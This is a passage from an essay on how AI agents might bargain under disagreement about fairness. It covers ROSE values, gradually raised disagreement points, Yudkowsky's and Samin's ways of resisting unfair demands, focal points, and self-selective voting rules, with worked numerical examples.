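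The dispute is limited, though, because every ROSE point gives each agent at least what it would expect if a coin toss decided who dictates the outcome. To see why, let s be the amount of currency by which each agent falls short of its best payoff at the ROSE point. Moving from there to agent 1's favourite outcome gains agent 1 exactly s. No possible outcome has a higher combined value than the ROSE point at that exchange rate, so agent 2 must lose at least s. Agent 2's payoff at the ROSE point is therefore at least halfway between what it gets when agent 1 dictates and its best payoff. The same holds for agent 1. In the example, the coin toss is worth 5 to each agent, so every ROSE point gives each of them at least 5.

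### Raising the disagreement point

Diffractor suggested treating the choice between ROSE points as another bargaining problem. Each agent gets at least 5 at every ROSE point, so the agents can agree to fall back on (5, 5) if the next round fails. Agent 1 can then ask for at most 8.75, because anything more would leave agent 2 with less than 5. With these lower maximums, the ROSE points move closer together.

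| Round | Disagreement point | Range of ROSE payoffs for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 5 to 8.75 |
| 2 | 5, 5 | 6.88 to 8.28 |
| 3 | 6.88, 6.88 | 7.58 to 8.11 |
| 4 | 7.58, 7.58 | 7.84 to 8.04 |

Each round reduces the distance to (8, 8) to three eighths of its previous value, and after ten rounds the distance is below 0.001. The distance shrinks because the higher disagreement point limits what each agent can ask for. If the agents instead bargained again from (0, 0) over the same outcomes, they would find the same three ROSE points.

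Diffractor had not proved that the process converges, and was unsure how it would work with more than two players. For two players, the proof looks short. Each new disagreement point gives an agent at least the average of its old disagreement payoff and the best payoff it could still get. The most it could still gain therefore falls by at least half each round. But this requires both agents to accept the ROSE value first. In the two-rule example, agent 2 would do better under either Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky than at the ROSE point of (7.5, 5), which is the same as the equal-sacrifice outcome.

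One reader objected that the agents approach the frontier without ever reaching it, so there is always something left to dispute, and a single obstinate player could threaten to destroy everything to avoid losing that small remainder. Diffractor replied that a player who refuses to agree in round 3 gets the disagreement point of round 3, which is already close to the frontier. Agents short of time could stop after ten rounds and lose almost nothing. Diffractor granted that a player can always choose to be obstinate, but thought the others could at least respond in a way that stops that player from profiting.

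This reply works only if the earlier rounds are binding. Suppose agent 2 can still force (0, 0) after five rounds, when the agents are arguing over less than 0.1. If agent 1 refused agent 2's demand and agent 2 carried out the threat, agent 1 would lose almost 8, so it should give in unless it is about 99% sure that agent 2 is bluffing. Programs have an advantage here because their code can carry out the last agreed outcome whenever a later round fails.

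### Conflicts that settle part of the dispute

*A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2008) presents an economic theory in which repeated disagreement provably ends at an efficient outcome. It replaces Nash's single disagreement point with a disagreement function, D, which gives the result of fighting over any set of outcomes still in dispute.

They illustrate this with two siblings who must divide an inheritance of 10 euros. If the siblings went to court over the whole sum, legal costs would consume 7, the sibling with the better lawyer would get 2, and the other would get 1. Neither would accept less than this, so they can settle those 3 euros now and argue only about the remaining 7. A court case over the 7 might again give them 2 and 1, so they can settle those too. If the stronger sibling always gets twice as much as the other, the final division is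 6.67 to 3.33. The siblings don't have to go through the rounds, because they could work out the final division and agree on it immediately.

The theory rests on one axiom, the independence of individually irrational alternatives: the agreement must not depend on outcomes that give some party less than it would get by fighting. Removing those outcomes leaves a smaller set, which has its own disagreement point, so the axiom applies again. If Sₜ is the set still in dispute in round t, then

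dₜ = D(Sₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = the outcomes in Sₜ that give every party at least dₜ

The axiom alone does not bring the parties to a single outcome, because the sets might stop shrinking while many outcomes remain. Esteban and Sákovics therefore add a condition on the conflict. There must be a fixed share ε, greater than zero, such that in every round at least one party i gains

dᵢ(new) − dᵢ(old) ≥ ε × (bᵢ − dᵢ(old))

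Here bᵢ is the most party i could get while the others stay at their old disagreement payoffs. Under this condition, the process provably ends at a single efficient outcome.

An earlier version of the theory, in Esteban and Sákovics's *Endogenous bargaining power*, required only that in each round some party do strictly better by fighting than in its worst remaining agreement. Under that condition alone, the gains could shrink too fast for the process to reach the frontier. The earlier version ruled this out by assuming that small changes in what is at stake cause only small changes in the result of a conflict. If the process stalled short of the frontier, fighting over what was left would still bring someone a definite gain. The rounds just before would then have brought almost as much, so the process could not have stalled there.

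The size of the share affects how fast the siblings settle but not how they divide the money. If lawyers always consumed 70% of the sum in dispute, about 0.28 euros would still be in dispute after ten rounds. At 99%, about 9 euros would be, but the process would still lead to a split of 6.67 and 3.33 euros.

Some conflicts settle most of the dispute in one round. Esteban and Sákovics describe a contest in which each party exerts effort to win the whole disputed surplus. Party i's chance of winning is σᵢrᵢ / (σ₁r₁ + σ₂r₂), where r is effort and σ is how effective that effort is. Effort reduces the party's payoff by rᵢ^α / α, with α above 2. Suppose one party is twice as effective as the other and α is 3. In equilibrium, the stronger party expects a net gain of about 59% of the surplus and the weaker one 26%. Fighting would waste the other 15%, which is what remains in dispute. If the same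 proportions hold in the next round, about 2% of the original surplus will remain.

The theory doesn't cover conflicts that destroy everything at stake. In the Scheduling Game, a missed meeting gives both agents 0 whichever slots they are arguing about, so that risk never narrows the dispute. The same is true of any two AI agents that get nothing without a deal.

The parties must also honour partial agreements if they later fight. Esteban and Sákovics think this is realistic, and point out that countries at war often agree not to bomb civilian targets. But the weaker sibling has a reason to avoid partial agreements. If the siblings took the result of the first court case as fixed and divided the other 7 euros in one step, both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would give 5.5 to the stronger sibling and 4.5 to the weaker. The siblings can therefore disagree about how many steps to use,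 since the weaker gets 1.17 euros more by settling in one step and the stronger gets 1.17 euros more by settling in many.

### Ten rounds that achieve almost nothing

Binding rounds can improve the outcome every time without taking the agents far above the PMM. DiGiovanni and colleagues extend their renegotiation programs to a fixed number of rounds, K. In each round, the programs announce sets of acceptable outcomes as before, and the result becomes the default for the next round. Proposition 5 in their paper applies to games in which at most one player can get its best possible payoff. In these games, for any K and any margin above the PMM, however small, some beliefs lead the agents to gain in every round and still finish within that margin.

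The territory example shows how this happens. The PMM is (0, 0), and the countries have ten rounds to divide land worth 100. In each round, each country sets a maximum on what the other may get. Aliceland expects Bobbesia to raise Aliceland's maximum by 9.9 per round, until it reaches 99. Aliceland therefore raises Bobbesia's maximum by only 0.1 per round, until it reaches 1. If Aliceland is right, they end at (99, 1), which is efficient.

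Aliceland has no reason to offer more. Bobbesia will already let it have 99, and if Aliceland raised Bobbesia's maximum, the programs might select an outcome that gives Aliceland less. Aliceland also should not demand more than 99 in the last round, even if it thinks Bobbesia might concede the entire territory. It would gain at most 1 if Bobbesia conceded all of it, and would otherwise be left with its round-nine payoff of 89.1. The demand would be worth making only if Aliceland were at least about 91% confident that Bobbesia would concede everything.

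If Bobbesia's beliefs mirror these, each country raises the other's maximum by 0.1 per round. They reach (0.1, 0.1) after the first round, (0.2, 0.2) after the second and (1, 1) after the tenth. Every round makes both countries better off, but after ten rounds land worth 98 still belongs to nobody.

Extra rounds wouldn't necessarily help. If each country gained 0.1 per round, they would use up the whole territory within 500 rounds. But if they knew in advance that they had 500 rounds, they could raise each other's maximum by 0.002 each time and still finish at (1, 1).

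These beliefs are rather contrived, and the proposition shows only that they are possible. More worryingly, correcting them might not change anything. If Bobbesia will never let Aliceland have more than 1, Aliceland gains nothing by being more generous, so the tiny offers are best replies to each other. Neither country would regret its own offers, unlike the stubborn agents in the Scheduling Game. Aliceland would have a reason to offer more if Bobbesia's program responded to larger offers with larger ones. In the proof, though, each agent is certain that the other's sets don't depend on its own.

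### What separates the two cases

The table compares the tiny offers with a rule that settles half of the remaining territory in every round and divides that half equally.

| After round | Payoffs if each round settles half | Still in dispute | Payoffs with gains of 0.1 | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25, 25 | 50 | 0.1, 0.1 | 99.8 |
| 2 | 37.5, 37.5 | 25 | 0.2, 0.2 | 99.6 |
| 5 | 48.4, 48.4 | 3.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 99 |
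| 10 | 49.95, 49.95 | 0.1 | 1, 1 | 98 |

Both processes keep the gains from earlier rounds and improve the outcome every time, but only the first has to settle at least a fixed share of what remains. If every round settles at least a share ε, then after t rounds no more than (1 − ε)ᵗ of the original dispute is left. With ε at one half, less than 0.1% is left after ten rounds. A smaller share also works but takes longer. At 10% per round, the countries need 44 rounds to bring the dispute below 1% of the original.

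The share must also not depend on how many rounds the parties expect. The tiny offers do not meet this condition, because the countries make them smaller when they have more rounds.

### Who would accept a fixed share

Countries that wanted to avoid (1, 1) could agree in advance that every round must settle half of what is left. But this rule doesn't determine how to divide that half. If they divide it equally each time, they approach (50, 50). If three quarters of it always goes to Aliceland, they approach (75, 25) just as quickly. Both countries can foresee this, so they will rank the rules for dividing it in opposite orders. If they can't agree on one, they return to rounds without a rule and may get little more than the PMM. The four premises of the regress hold again, with almost the entire territory at stake.

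Aliceland could try to enforce quick progress on its own by rejecting any round that settles less than half of what remains. But Bobbesia could meet this condition with a proposal that settles half and gives Bobbesia nearly all of that half.

The proposals for gradual bargaining justify their steps in different ways. Esteban and Sákovics object that only a vague idea of fairness supports the equal averaging in Raiffa's solution. In their own theory, the parties' strength in a conflict determines how much each round settles and who benefits, so the parties don't have to accept a share. That avoids the dispute over the rule, but it would presumably give developers a reason to build agents that fight better.

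The steps might also arise without any rule. *Integrating Raiffa and Nash approaches to bargaining using interim agreements* models parties who can make interim agreements and whose equilibrium play follows a step-by-step path like Raiffa's. As the frictions in bargaining disappear, the path leads to the Nash solution. Agents that bargained this way would not need to negotiate the size of each step. But an agent that does better under Kalai-Smorodinsky could still object to this form of bargaining, as it could to van Damme's shrinking sets.

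A party would have less reason to object to a higher disagreement point if the final outcome stayed the same. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, studies parties that know their disagreement point but not yet whether the set of possible agreements will expand. In the meantime, they would like to move to a better disagreement point without affecting the final outcome, whether or not the set expands. Rachmilevitch shows that only the proportional solutions, which divide all gains in a fixed ratio, allow this and meet three more standard requirements.

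Agents that have already agreed on a ratio can therefore raise the disagreement point safely. The agents in the two-rule example had not agreed on one, and the higher disagreement point of (5, 6.67) moved the outcome under both rules to (5.83, 8.33). Agent 1 got about 0.83 less than it would have if its own rule had been used from the start, and agent 2 got about 1.67 less than it would have under its own.

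## Responding to unfair demands without a shared rule

Raising the disagreement point safely required the agents to agree first on a ratio for dividing the gains. Without such an agreement, an agent can still use its own idea of fairness to decide how to answer an offer it thinks unfair. If it rejected every such offer, both sides would lose the whole deal over a slight difference of opinion, but if it accepted them all, others would learn to demand more. As a compromise, it can accept some unfair offers, but only in ways that leave the other side no better off for having made them.

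*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduced this problem with an example of four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One agent's code shows that it will cooperate only if it may defect once while the other cooperates throughout, which would give it 14 and the other agent 9. Yudkowsky thinks the other agent should refuse, even though 9 is more than the 8 it would get from mutual defection, because anyone who could read the code of an agent that accepted would never offer it more.

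The same agent could accept (10, 11). That is worse for both than the (12, 12) it considers fair, so the other side gains nothing by demanding more than 12.

### Lists of concessions

Yudkowsky suggested that each agent write a list of outcomes it would accept, starting with the one it thinks fair. One example list begins with (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). Each step lowers the payoff of the agent that wrote the list by 2 and its counterpart's by 1. The counterpart writes its own list, and they settle where the two lists meet.

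Suppose two agents are dividing a pie of 100. Agent 1 thinks (50, 50) is fair and agent 2 thinks (45, 55) is. Agent 1's list of splits runs (50, 50), (48, 49), (46, 48) and so on, while agent 2's runs (45, 55), (44, 53), (43, 51) and so on. After five steps both lists reach (40, 45). Either agent would have got 5 more by accepting the other's fair split at the start, and together they have wasted 15.

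In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each agent what the other thinks is fair for it. Here that gives (45, 50), which is better for both and wastes only 5. In the two-rule example it gives (5, 6.67), the same floor as before. An agent can't raise its own payoff by changing its idea of fairness, because that affects only what the other agent gets.

If a response to unfair demands only removes the gain from exaggerating, an agent still loses nothing by trying it. One reader imagined agents that break ties by choosing whatever is worst for everyone else. Such an agent could leave its counterpart with almost nothing and be no worse off itself. A comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes an agent that demands 70 in the hope that its counterpart will give in. If the counterpart does, the agent gets 70, and otherwise it gets what a smaller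 demand would have brought.

Yudkowsky's steps discourage this by taking something off the other side's payoff. Let c be the amount an agent takes off for every unit it gives up itself, so that c is 0.5 in Yudkowsky's list and 0 under Armstrong's rule. If agent 2 thinks it deserves D more than agent 1 thinks it does, and both use the same c, they waste

D × (1 + c) / (1 − c)

An agent gains on average by exaggerating only if the share of pushovers among its counterparts is above c, assuming that the rest agree on what is fair. The table shows the trade-off when D is 5.

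| c | Final payoffs | Wasted | Share of pushovers above which exaggerating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45, 50 | 5 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 44.4, 49.4 | 6.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40, 45 | 15 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 25, 30 | 45 | 80% |

Two sincere agents would not fight over the choice of c, because both do better when c is low and each gains by lowering its own. They can also reach a settlement using different values. If agent 1 uses 0 and agent 2 uses 0.5, they settle at (42.5, 50). A higher c is worthwhile only as protection against counterparts that would otherwise exaggerate, and an agent can only guess how many of those there are.

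### Refusing at random

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) describes a version that needs no second list, taken from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky. Agent 2 proposes a division of the pie, and agent 1 either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If agent 2 demands 60, agent 1 accepts with a probability just under 5/6. Agent 2 then expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50, so it would have done better to ask for 50. In general, agent 1 accepts any demand x above 50 with a probability just under 50/x.

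A comment on the 2013 post had suggested something similar: an agent that thinks (12, 12) is fair should accept (11, 13) with probability 0.8 when refusal gives both agents 8. The other agent then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would get from the fair split. Samin's version lowers the probability a little further, so that the other agent does slightly worse by making the unfair demand.

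If agent 1 always refused offers below 50, it would deter agent 2 just as well, but agent 1 would get nothing when agent 2 demanded 60. By refusing at random, agent 1 would get about 33 on average against the same demand.

If agent 1 thinks 50 is fair and agent 2 sincerely believes that its own fair share is 55, agent 1 accepts about ten times in eleven. Agent 2 then averages 50 and agent 1 averages 40.9, so together they lose 9.1. The table extends this to larger disagreements, with agent 1 still thinking 50 is fair, and adds the losses from the other two methods.

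| Agent 2's idea of its fair share | Chance that agent 1 accepts | Agent 1's average payoff | Lost through refusals | Lost with lists (c = 0.5) | Lost under Armstrong's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 91% | 40.9 | 9.1 | 15 | 5 |
| 60 | 83% | 33.3 | 16.7 | 30 | 10 |
| 70 | 71% | 21.4 | 28.6 | 60 | 20 |
| 90 | 56% | 5.6 | 44.4 | 100 | 40 |

When the disagreement is small, random refusal loses nearly 2 units for each unit of difference. Losses from large disagreements are limited because agent 1 accepts at least half the time, whatever agent 2 demands. The lists do badly in the bottom rows of the table because they no longer share any outcome that both agents prefer to failure.

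When failing to agree is worse than getting nothing, agent 1 can refuse less often and still deter agent 2. If refusing a demand for 60 led to a war that left each side with −50, agent 1 could accept just under ten times in eleven. Its average loss would barely change, at about 18 instead of 17, because the rarer refusals do more harm. Samin gives a starker case based on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who commits to going straight gets 5 if the other swerves, compared with 2 from a fair arrangement, and −100 if they crash. The other driver should swerve 97% of the time. This is much better than never swerving, but it leaves a 3% chance of a crash when the first driver has committed to going straight.

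The guaranteed minimum that renegotiation programs try to secure makes refusal a weaker deterrent. If a fallback of (0, 0) replaced the war, agent 2 would lose less from a refusal, so agent 1 would have to refuse one in six demands for 60 instead of one in eleven.

Agent 1 also needs to know what each outcome is worth to agent 2. If it knows nothing about this, Samin advises not giving in at all. Yudkowsky adds that a penalty has to take into account the other side's alternatives. Selling half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price does not punish a buyer who can get the rest elsewhere on the same terms.

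The problem is worse when agents can make repeated offers. Suppose agent 2 demands 90, and agent 1 accepts slightly more than half the time. If agent 2 proposes an equal split whenever agent 1 refuses, it averages about 72. Agent 1 could make every refusal final, but one of Samin's readers objected that a counterpart may return with a better offer for honest reasons, such as finding that its alternative was worse than it expected. The reader knew of no rule that would allow such deals without also rewarding agent 2's tactic, and nobody offers one in the replies.

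### What the agents can still dispute

The agents don't need to agree on a procedure in advance, but they may still want different ones. In the earlier disagreement between 50 and 55, if agent 2 makes the proposal, agent 1 averages 40.9 and agent 2 averages 50. If agent 1 proposes an equal split instead, agent 2 accepts just under nine times in ten, because it thinks agent 1 deserves only 45, and both average about 45. Each agent would therefore rather make the proposal.

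The agents can also negotiate again over whatever they are about to waste. Armstrong pointed out that agents facing an inefficient result could each offer to move their ideas of fairness towards the middle if the other did the same, and that this negotiation leaves room for blackmail. At (45, 50) the agents have 5 units left to divide and no agreed way to divide them, so the regress starts again. But they are now arguing over 5 units instead of the original 100, provided that they can hold each other to (45, 50) if the new talks fail.

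What counts as fair remains an open question. Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and left finding it for later. The size of the loss depends on how far apart the agents' definitions are, and the method does not bring them closer. An agent gains nothing by exaggerating to a counterpart that penalises exaggeration, but an agent that sincerely believes it deserves 90 will keep asking for 90.

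### A counterpart that has already committed

An agent that refuses an unfair offer gets less than it would have by accepting. In the example, agent 1 would have got 45 by accepting agent 2's terms, but averages 40.9 by sometimes refusing them. Refusing can make up for this loss only if it leads others to demand less, and it can't change a demand that agent 2 fixed before it knew how agent 1 would respond.

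This was at issue when Samin commented on DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda for research on SPIs, which don't require agents to agree on a fair deal. Samin, citing the 2024 post, expected smart agents to agree on one easily if they follow a logical decision theory. An agent that follows such a theory chooses as if its choice also determines what every accurate predictor of that choice will predict.

Samin argues in the post that an agent should respond the same way even if its counterpart commits first. If agent 2 has already bound itself to demanding 60, agent 1 should still accept with a probability just under 5/6, because being more lenient towards existing commitments would encourage others to make them. Samin applies this even to a counterpart as unresponsive as a stone with a threat written on it. Agents that foresee this response have no reason to commit to an unfair demand, and if one does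 so anyway, the two sides usually still reach a deal.

DiGiovanni replied that this overlooks the actual difficulty. Committing to an unfair demand is a mistake for an agent that knows it faces Samin's policy, but the agent may have committed when it expected a different policy.

Suppose agent 2 must commit now to a demand for a share of the pie, and thinks there is a 10% chance that agent 1 will accept any demand and a 90% chance that it refuses at random. Demanding 50 brings 50 for certain, while demanding 90 averages about 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 50 = 54. Agent 2 therefore demands 90, and agent 1, which in fact refuses at random, averages 5.6. Samin's policy makes an unfair demand only barely unprofitable, so it deters a counterpart only if that counterpart is almost sure of facing it.

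Agent 1 could leave a wider margin by refusing more often. If agent 2 sees a 10% chance of a pushover, it would stop demanding 90 only if it expected agent 1 to accept less than about 51% of the time, instead of 56%. If agent 2 put the chance of a pushover at 50%, the acceptance rate would have to fall below 11%, and if it put the chance above five ninths, no rate of refusal would deter it. Agent 1 doesn't know which of these counterparts it will meet, and a wider margin wastes more whenever the disagreement is sincere. A wider margin may be unnecessary, though, because agent 2 may also worry about agents that refuse every unfair demand. An 8% chance of meeting one is enough to cancel the attraction of the 10% chance of a pushover.

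In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni had argued more generally that a policy of demanding a fair share and punishing unfair demands settles bargaining only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the counterpart chooses its own policy as the best reply to that policy. It is odd for an agent to count on the second condition while refusing to adapt its own policy to the counterpart's. Agent 2 can count on its own firmness too, as both agents did in the Scheduling Game. One of Samin's readers made the same objection, but added that some considerations, such as cooperation between potential targets, might still favour the side resisting threats.

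Agent 2 might avoid the mistake by looking before it commits, but it might not want to. As DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), agent 1's program could include a clause that demands more from anyone who looked first, in the expectation that those who look are likely to adapt. Suppose looking means facing a demand for 60, which leaves agent 2 with at most 40. If a clash would leave it with nothing, agent 2 does better to commit blindly to an equal split when it is more than 80% confident that agent 1's demand will be compatible. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* adds that an agent might shut off information about the other's commitments in order to show that early demands can't influence it.

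A shared decision theory would not be enough to rule this out. Two agents could both follow a logical decision theory but model the problem differently or disagree about which evidence is important, so neither could assume that its own choice determines the other's. It is also unclear what such a theory recommends here. When a reader asked Samin for a formal version that implies the recommended play, another reader recalled Yudkowsky calling that an open problem.

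Yudkowsky's lists also make failed bargaining less harmful, so they can encourage larger demands, as SPIs can. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI called Clippy doesn't mind conflict much and is confident that its counterpart, Friendly, will back down. Clippy therefore refuses to exchange lists, in case Friendly responds by demanding more.

Samin shows that random refusal makes unfair demands unprofitable for a counterpart that understands the policy, and limits the damage when the counterpart doesn't. If two AI systems each lock in a rigid demand for 60% of a resource, both get nothing. If one of them instead refuses the other's demand at random, they reach a deal about five times in six. DiGiovanni shows that incompatible commitments remain possible between capable agents, not that they are likely. According to the 2023 post, smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict for the most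 part, since a wider range of counterparts will accept a fair demand than an unfair one.

DiGiovanni seems to be right on the narrow point, because no policy that agent 1 adopts can correct a belief that agent 2 has already acted on. How much this matters depends on timing. If a developer publishes its agent's policy long before any dispute, in a form others can check, counterparts are less likely to guess wrong about it, and the policy then needs only a small margin to deter them.

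## Focal points, rules that select themselves and third parties

Two agents that refuse each other's demands at random lose part of the pie whenever they sincerely disagree about fairness. They would lose nothing if both already expected to use the same procedure. The third premise of the regress, that they share no procedure for choosing procedures, would then be false. The agents might come to share this expectation without negotiating.

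### Outcomes that stand out

A focal point is an outcome or rule that parties converge on because it stands out to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) recounts his example of two army commanders who each want to stop advancing without fighting a costly battle. If a river runs between them, each can expect the other to stop there, even if they never speak. The river may leave one army with less territory, but its commander still has to accept it as the line, because crossing means a battle.

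Schelling thought focal points would also work for parties who can talk. If talks have a deadline, each side must settle on a final position at the last moment without hearing the other's reply. Both can foresee which outcome will stand out then, so that outcome influences what they ask for earlier.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a symmetrical SPI is a natural choice in a symmetrical game. In the Demand Game, every lottery that favours Aliceland has a mirror image that favours Bobbesia, so neither stands out. Replacing war with (1, 1) does stand out, because (1, 1) is the only efficient pair of payoffs that treats the two countries alike. Focal points should also help with choices that hardly affect who gets what, such as which selection function two renegotiation programs will share.

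### When each side has its own focal point

Focal points work much less well when the parties want different things. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) reports experiments in which two people each chose X or Y without communicating and earned money only if their choices matched. X was the label that stood out. When the payoffs differed, one player earned more if both chose X and the other if both chose Y.

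| Payoffs from a match | Players who chose X | Chance that two random players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

When the payoffs differed by ten cents, players with the label to guide them matched less than half the time, which is worse than if each had tossed a coin. Players who would earn more from X were less likely to choose it than those who would earn less. With larger differences, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes improved coordination when the payoffs were equal but not when they differed.

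Communication doesn't reliably solve this. The American Economic Association describes an experiment in which players negotiated over disks on a screen. The layout suggested that each player should take the disks on their own side, but in many pairs both players claimed the most valuable disk and waited for the other to withdraw.

The parties may also find two principles equally natural. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews experiments in which two people divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a personal prize, which in one experiment was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. A player's utility is the number of tickets they receive, so a 50-50 split gives both the same gain in utility, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both select it. To equalize expected winnings, the players must instead give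 20 tickets to the $20 player and 80 to the $5 player, so each expects $4.

Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, reports that when each player knew only their own prize, almost all pairs split the tickets equally. When both knew both prizes, agreements averaged about halfway between equal tickets and equal money, and varied far more. Between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree, depending on the condition. Pairs failed most often when both players knew enough to apply more than one principle, or when they were unsure what the other knew.

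The economist Alvin Roth explained these failures with a model in which the players consider only the demands that the competing principles suggest. Suppose the $20 player demands either 50 tickets or 20, and the $5 player demands either 50 or 80. In the equilibrium where both randomise, the $20 player demands 50 with probability 3/8 and the $5 player demands 80 with probability 3/5. They fail to agree 22.5% of the time, for the same reason as the agents in the game of naming rules. Crawford notes that a later experiment found the model didn't fully explain how the failure rate varied.

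Players could also influence which principles were available. When only the $20 player knew both prizes, that player usually refused to reveal the larger one, which left equal tickets as the only principle both could apply. Many $5 players suspected unfair treatment, but most settled for 50-50 anyway. An AI agent could likewise block a rival principle by hiding the information needed to apply it.

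In the two-rule example, the agents could disagree even about using a fair coin. Agent 1 could argue instead for the odds that equalise the agents' expected payoffs, which would select Kalai-Smorodinsky with certainty.

### How a focal point takes hold

History can make one option stand out. In the lottery experiments, telling players how many "chips" the other's prize was worth, but not the value of a chip, had little effect, although it allowed the same arguments as telling them its value in money. People bring expectations about money, but not about chips, from outside the laboratory.

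Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, tried to create such expectations. They designed a bargaining game in which the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, utilitarian and equal-gains solutions gave different outcomes. Groups of twelve people first played ten practice rounds against a computer whose demands moved towards one of these solutions, then forty rounds against each other. The practice could make a group start near any of the four. But groups that started near the utilitarian or equal-gains solution drifted away from it, because players kept adjusting their demands to earn slightly more. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions were both so close to the game's equilibria that the experiment couldn't show which would last. Afterwards, people tended to say that whatever their group had ended up doing was fair.

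A developer whose agents are already in wide use might therefore establish its preferred rule by habit, provided that other agents can't gain by departing from it. A small difference between the parties' roles can have a similar effect. Isoni and colleagues describe a game in which each player preferred a different equilibrium. The players reached the row player's favourite in 19% of cases initially, in 62% when the row player moved first, even though the other player couldn't see the move, and in 96% when only the row player could send a message. Letting only one player send a message avoids most failures, but agents that understood this would compete to be the sender.

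Language models may not find the same things salient. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* found that models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups, and that more reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then picked the first option on a list that the researchers had shuffled. Asking models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans did help. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) notes that agents can't rely on shared reasoning if their conventions or labels differ. For example, two agents that both pick the first rule on a list will clash if their lists start with different rules.

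### Rules that select themselves

If no rule stands out, the agents could look for one that would select itself. A group that elects candidates with a voting rule could use the same rule to choose among voting rules. As before, voters rank the rules by the candidates those rules would elect. If the rule in use wins, economists call it self-selective, and the group seems to need no higher rule.

*Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) considers rules that pick a single winner, elect any candidate whom everyone ranks first, and don't depend on the candidates' names. It proves that, with three or more candidates, such a rule selects itself for all possible preferences and against every finite list of rivals if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that it always elects the same voter's favourite.

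Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* gives an example in which the Borda count does not select itself. The Borda count gives a candidate one point from each voter for every candidate that voter ranks lower. Two voters rank five candidates a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Candidate b wins with 9 points to 8 for a. The voters then use the Borda count to choose between keeping it, which elects b, and a dictatorship of the first voter, which elects a. They choose the dictatorship because two of the three prefer a to b.

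The result changes because neither rule would elect c, d or e, so those options no longer affect it. Koray shows that a rule passes every such test only if it is efficient and removing rejected options doesn't change its choice. The second condition resembles Nash's fourth axiom, which protected the Nash demand in van Damme's game.

Passing the test in a particular dispute is much easier, and several rules can pass at once. Koray and Slinko describe an example with 19 voters in which four rules elect four different candidates. The Borda count elects a. A Condorcet method, which elects any candidate who beats each of the others head to head, elects b. Plurality with a runoff elects c, and simple plurality elects d.

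| Voters | Ranking of candidates | Ranking of rules |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | a, c, b, d | Borda, runoff, Condorcet, plurality |
| 4 | b, a, c, d | Condorcet, Borda, runoff, plurality |
| 5 | c, a, b, d | Runoff, Borda, Condorcet, plurality |
| 6 | d, b, a, c | Plurality, Condorcet, Borda, runoff |

The vote over rules is the original vote with each option replaced by the rule that would choose it, so each rule selects itself. The six voters who want d can defend plurality on the same grounds that others use to defend the Borda count.

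Bargaining solutions have the same problem. Suppose the agents in the two-rule example let a bargaining solution choose the odds of using each rule, and get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution chooses itself 100% of the time. Kalai-Smorodinsky selects (5.71, 8.57), which uses its own outcome only 43% of the time, so it fails the test of selecting itself. But agent 1 can switch to the equal-gains solution, which also gives it 6.67 and passes. Each agent then has a rule that passes the test, so they still disagree.

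Koray and Slinko object that Koray's original test is too strict, because it compares a rule with alternatives that no society would consider. If the society admits only efficient rules and tests each one against a sufficiently varied set of the others, one more kind of rule passes, the kind that always picks the efficient option a particular voter likes least. With two bargainers, that option is the other's favourite, so the rule makes the other bargainer a dictator.

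### Rules that survive a vote

A rule doesn't have to beat every rival if it is already in force. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson 2000, final version 2004) studies groups that vote on whether to change the status quo. A voting rule is a quota s, the number of votes a change needs. It is self-stable if no other quota would get s votes against it. Voters don't yet know which changes they will support, but each knows how likely they are to support one.

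Suppose four voters each have a 1% chance of favouring a change and six have a 99% chance. The four like a quota of 8 best and the six like a quota of 4. Majority rule, a quota of 6, isn't self-stable because the six have enough votes to lower it. Quotas of 7 and 8 are self-stable because six votes are too few to lower them.

Other groups have several very different self-stable quotas. If five voters each have a 1% chance of favouring a change and eleven each have a 99% chance, the self-stable quotas are 6, 12, 13 and 14. Some groups have none, such as Barbera and Jackson's example of five voters whose chances of favouring a change are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 3/8 and 3/16. All five would vote to raise a quota of 1 or lower a quota of 5, two would vote to raise 2 to 3, three would vote to lower 3 to 2, and four would vote to lower 4 to 3.

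A group can avoid this by using a different quota for changes to the rule. Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions, with unanimity for changing that rule, is always self-stable. The group can also require unanimity to change the unanimity requirement, and do the same at every higher level, which ends the regress.

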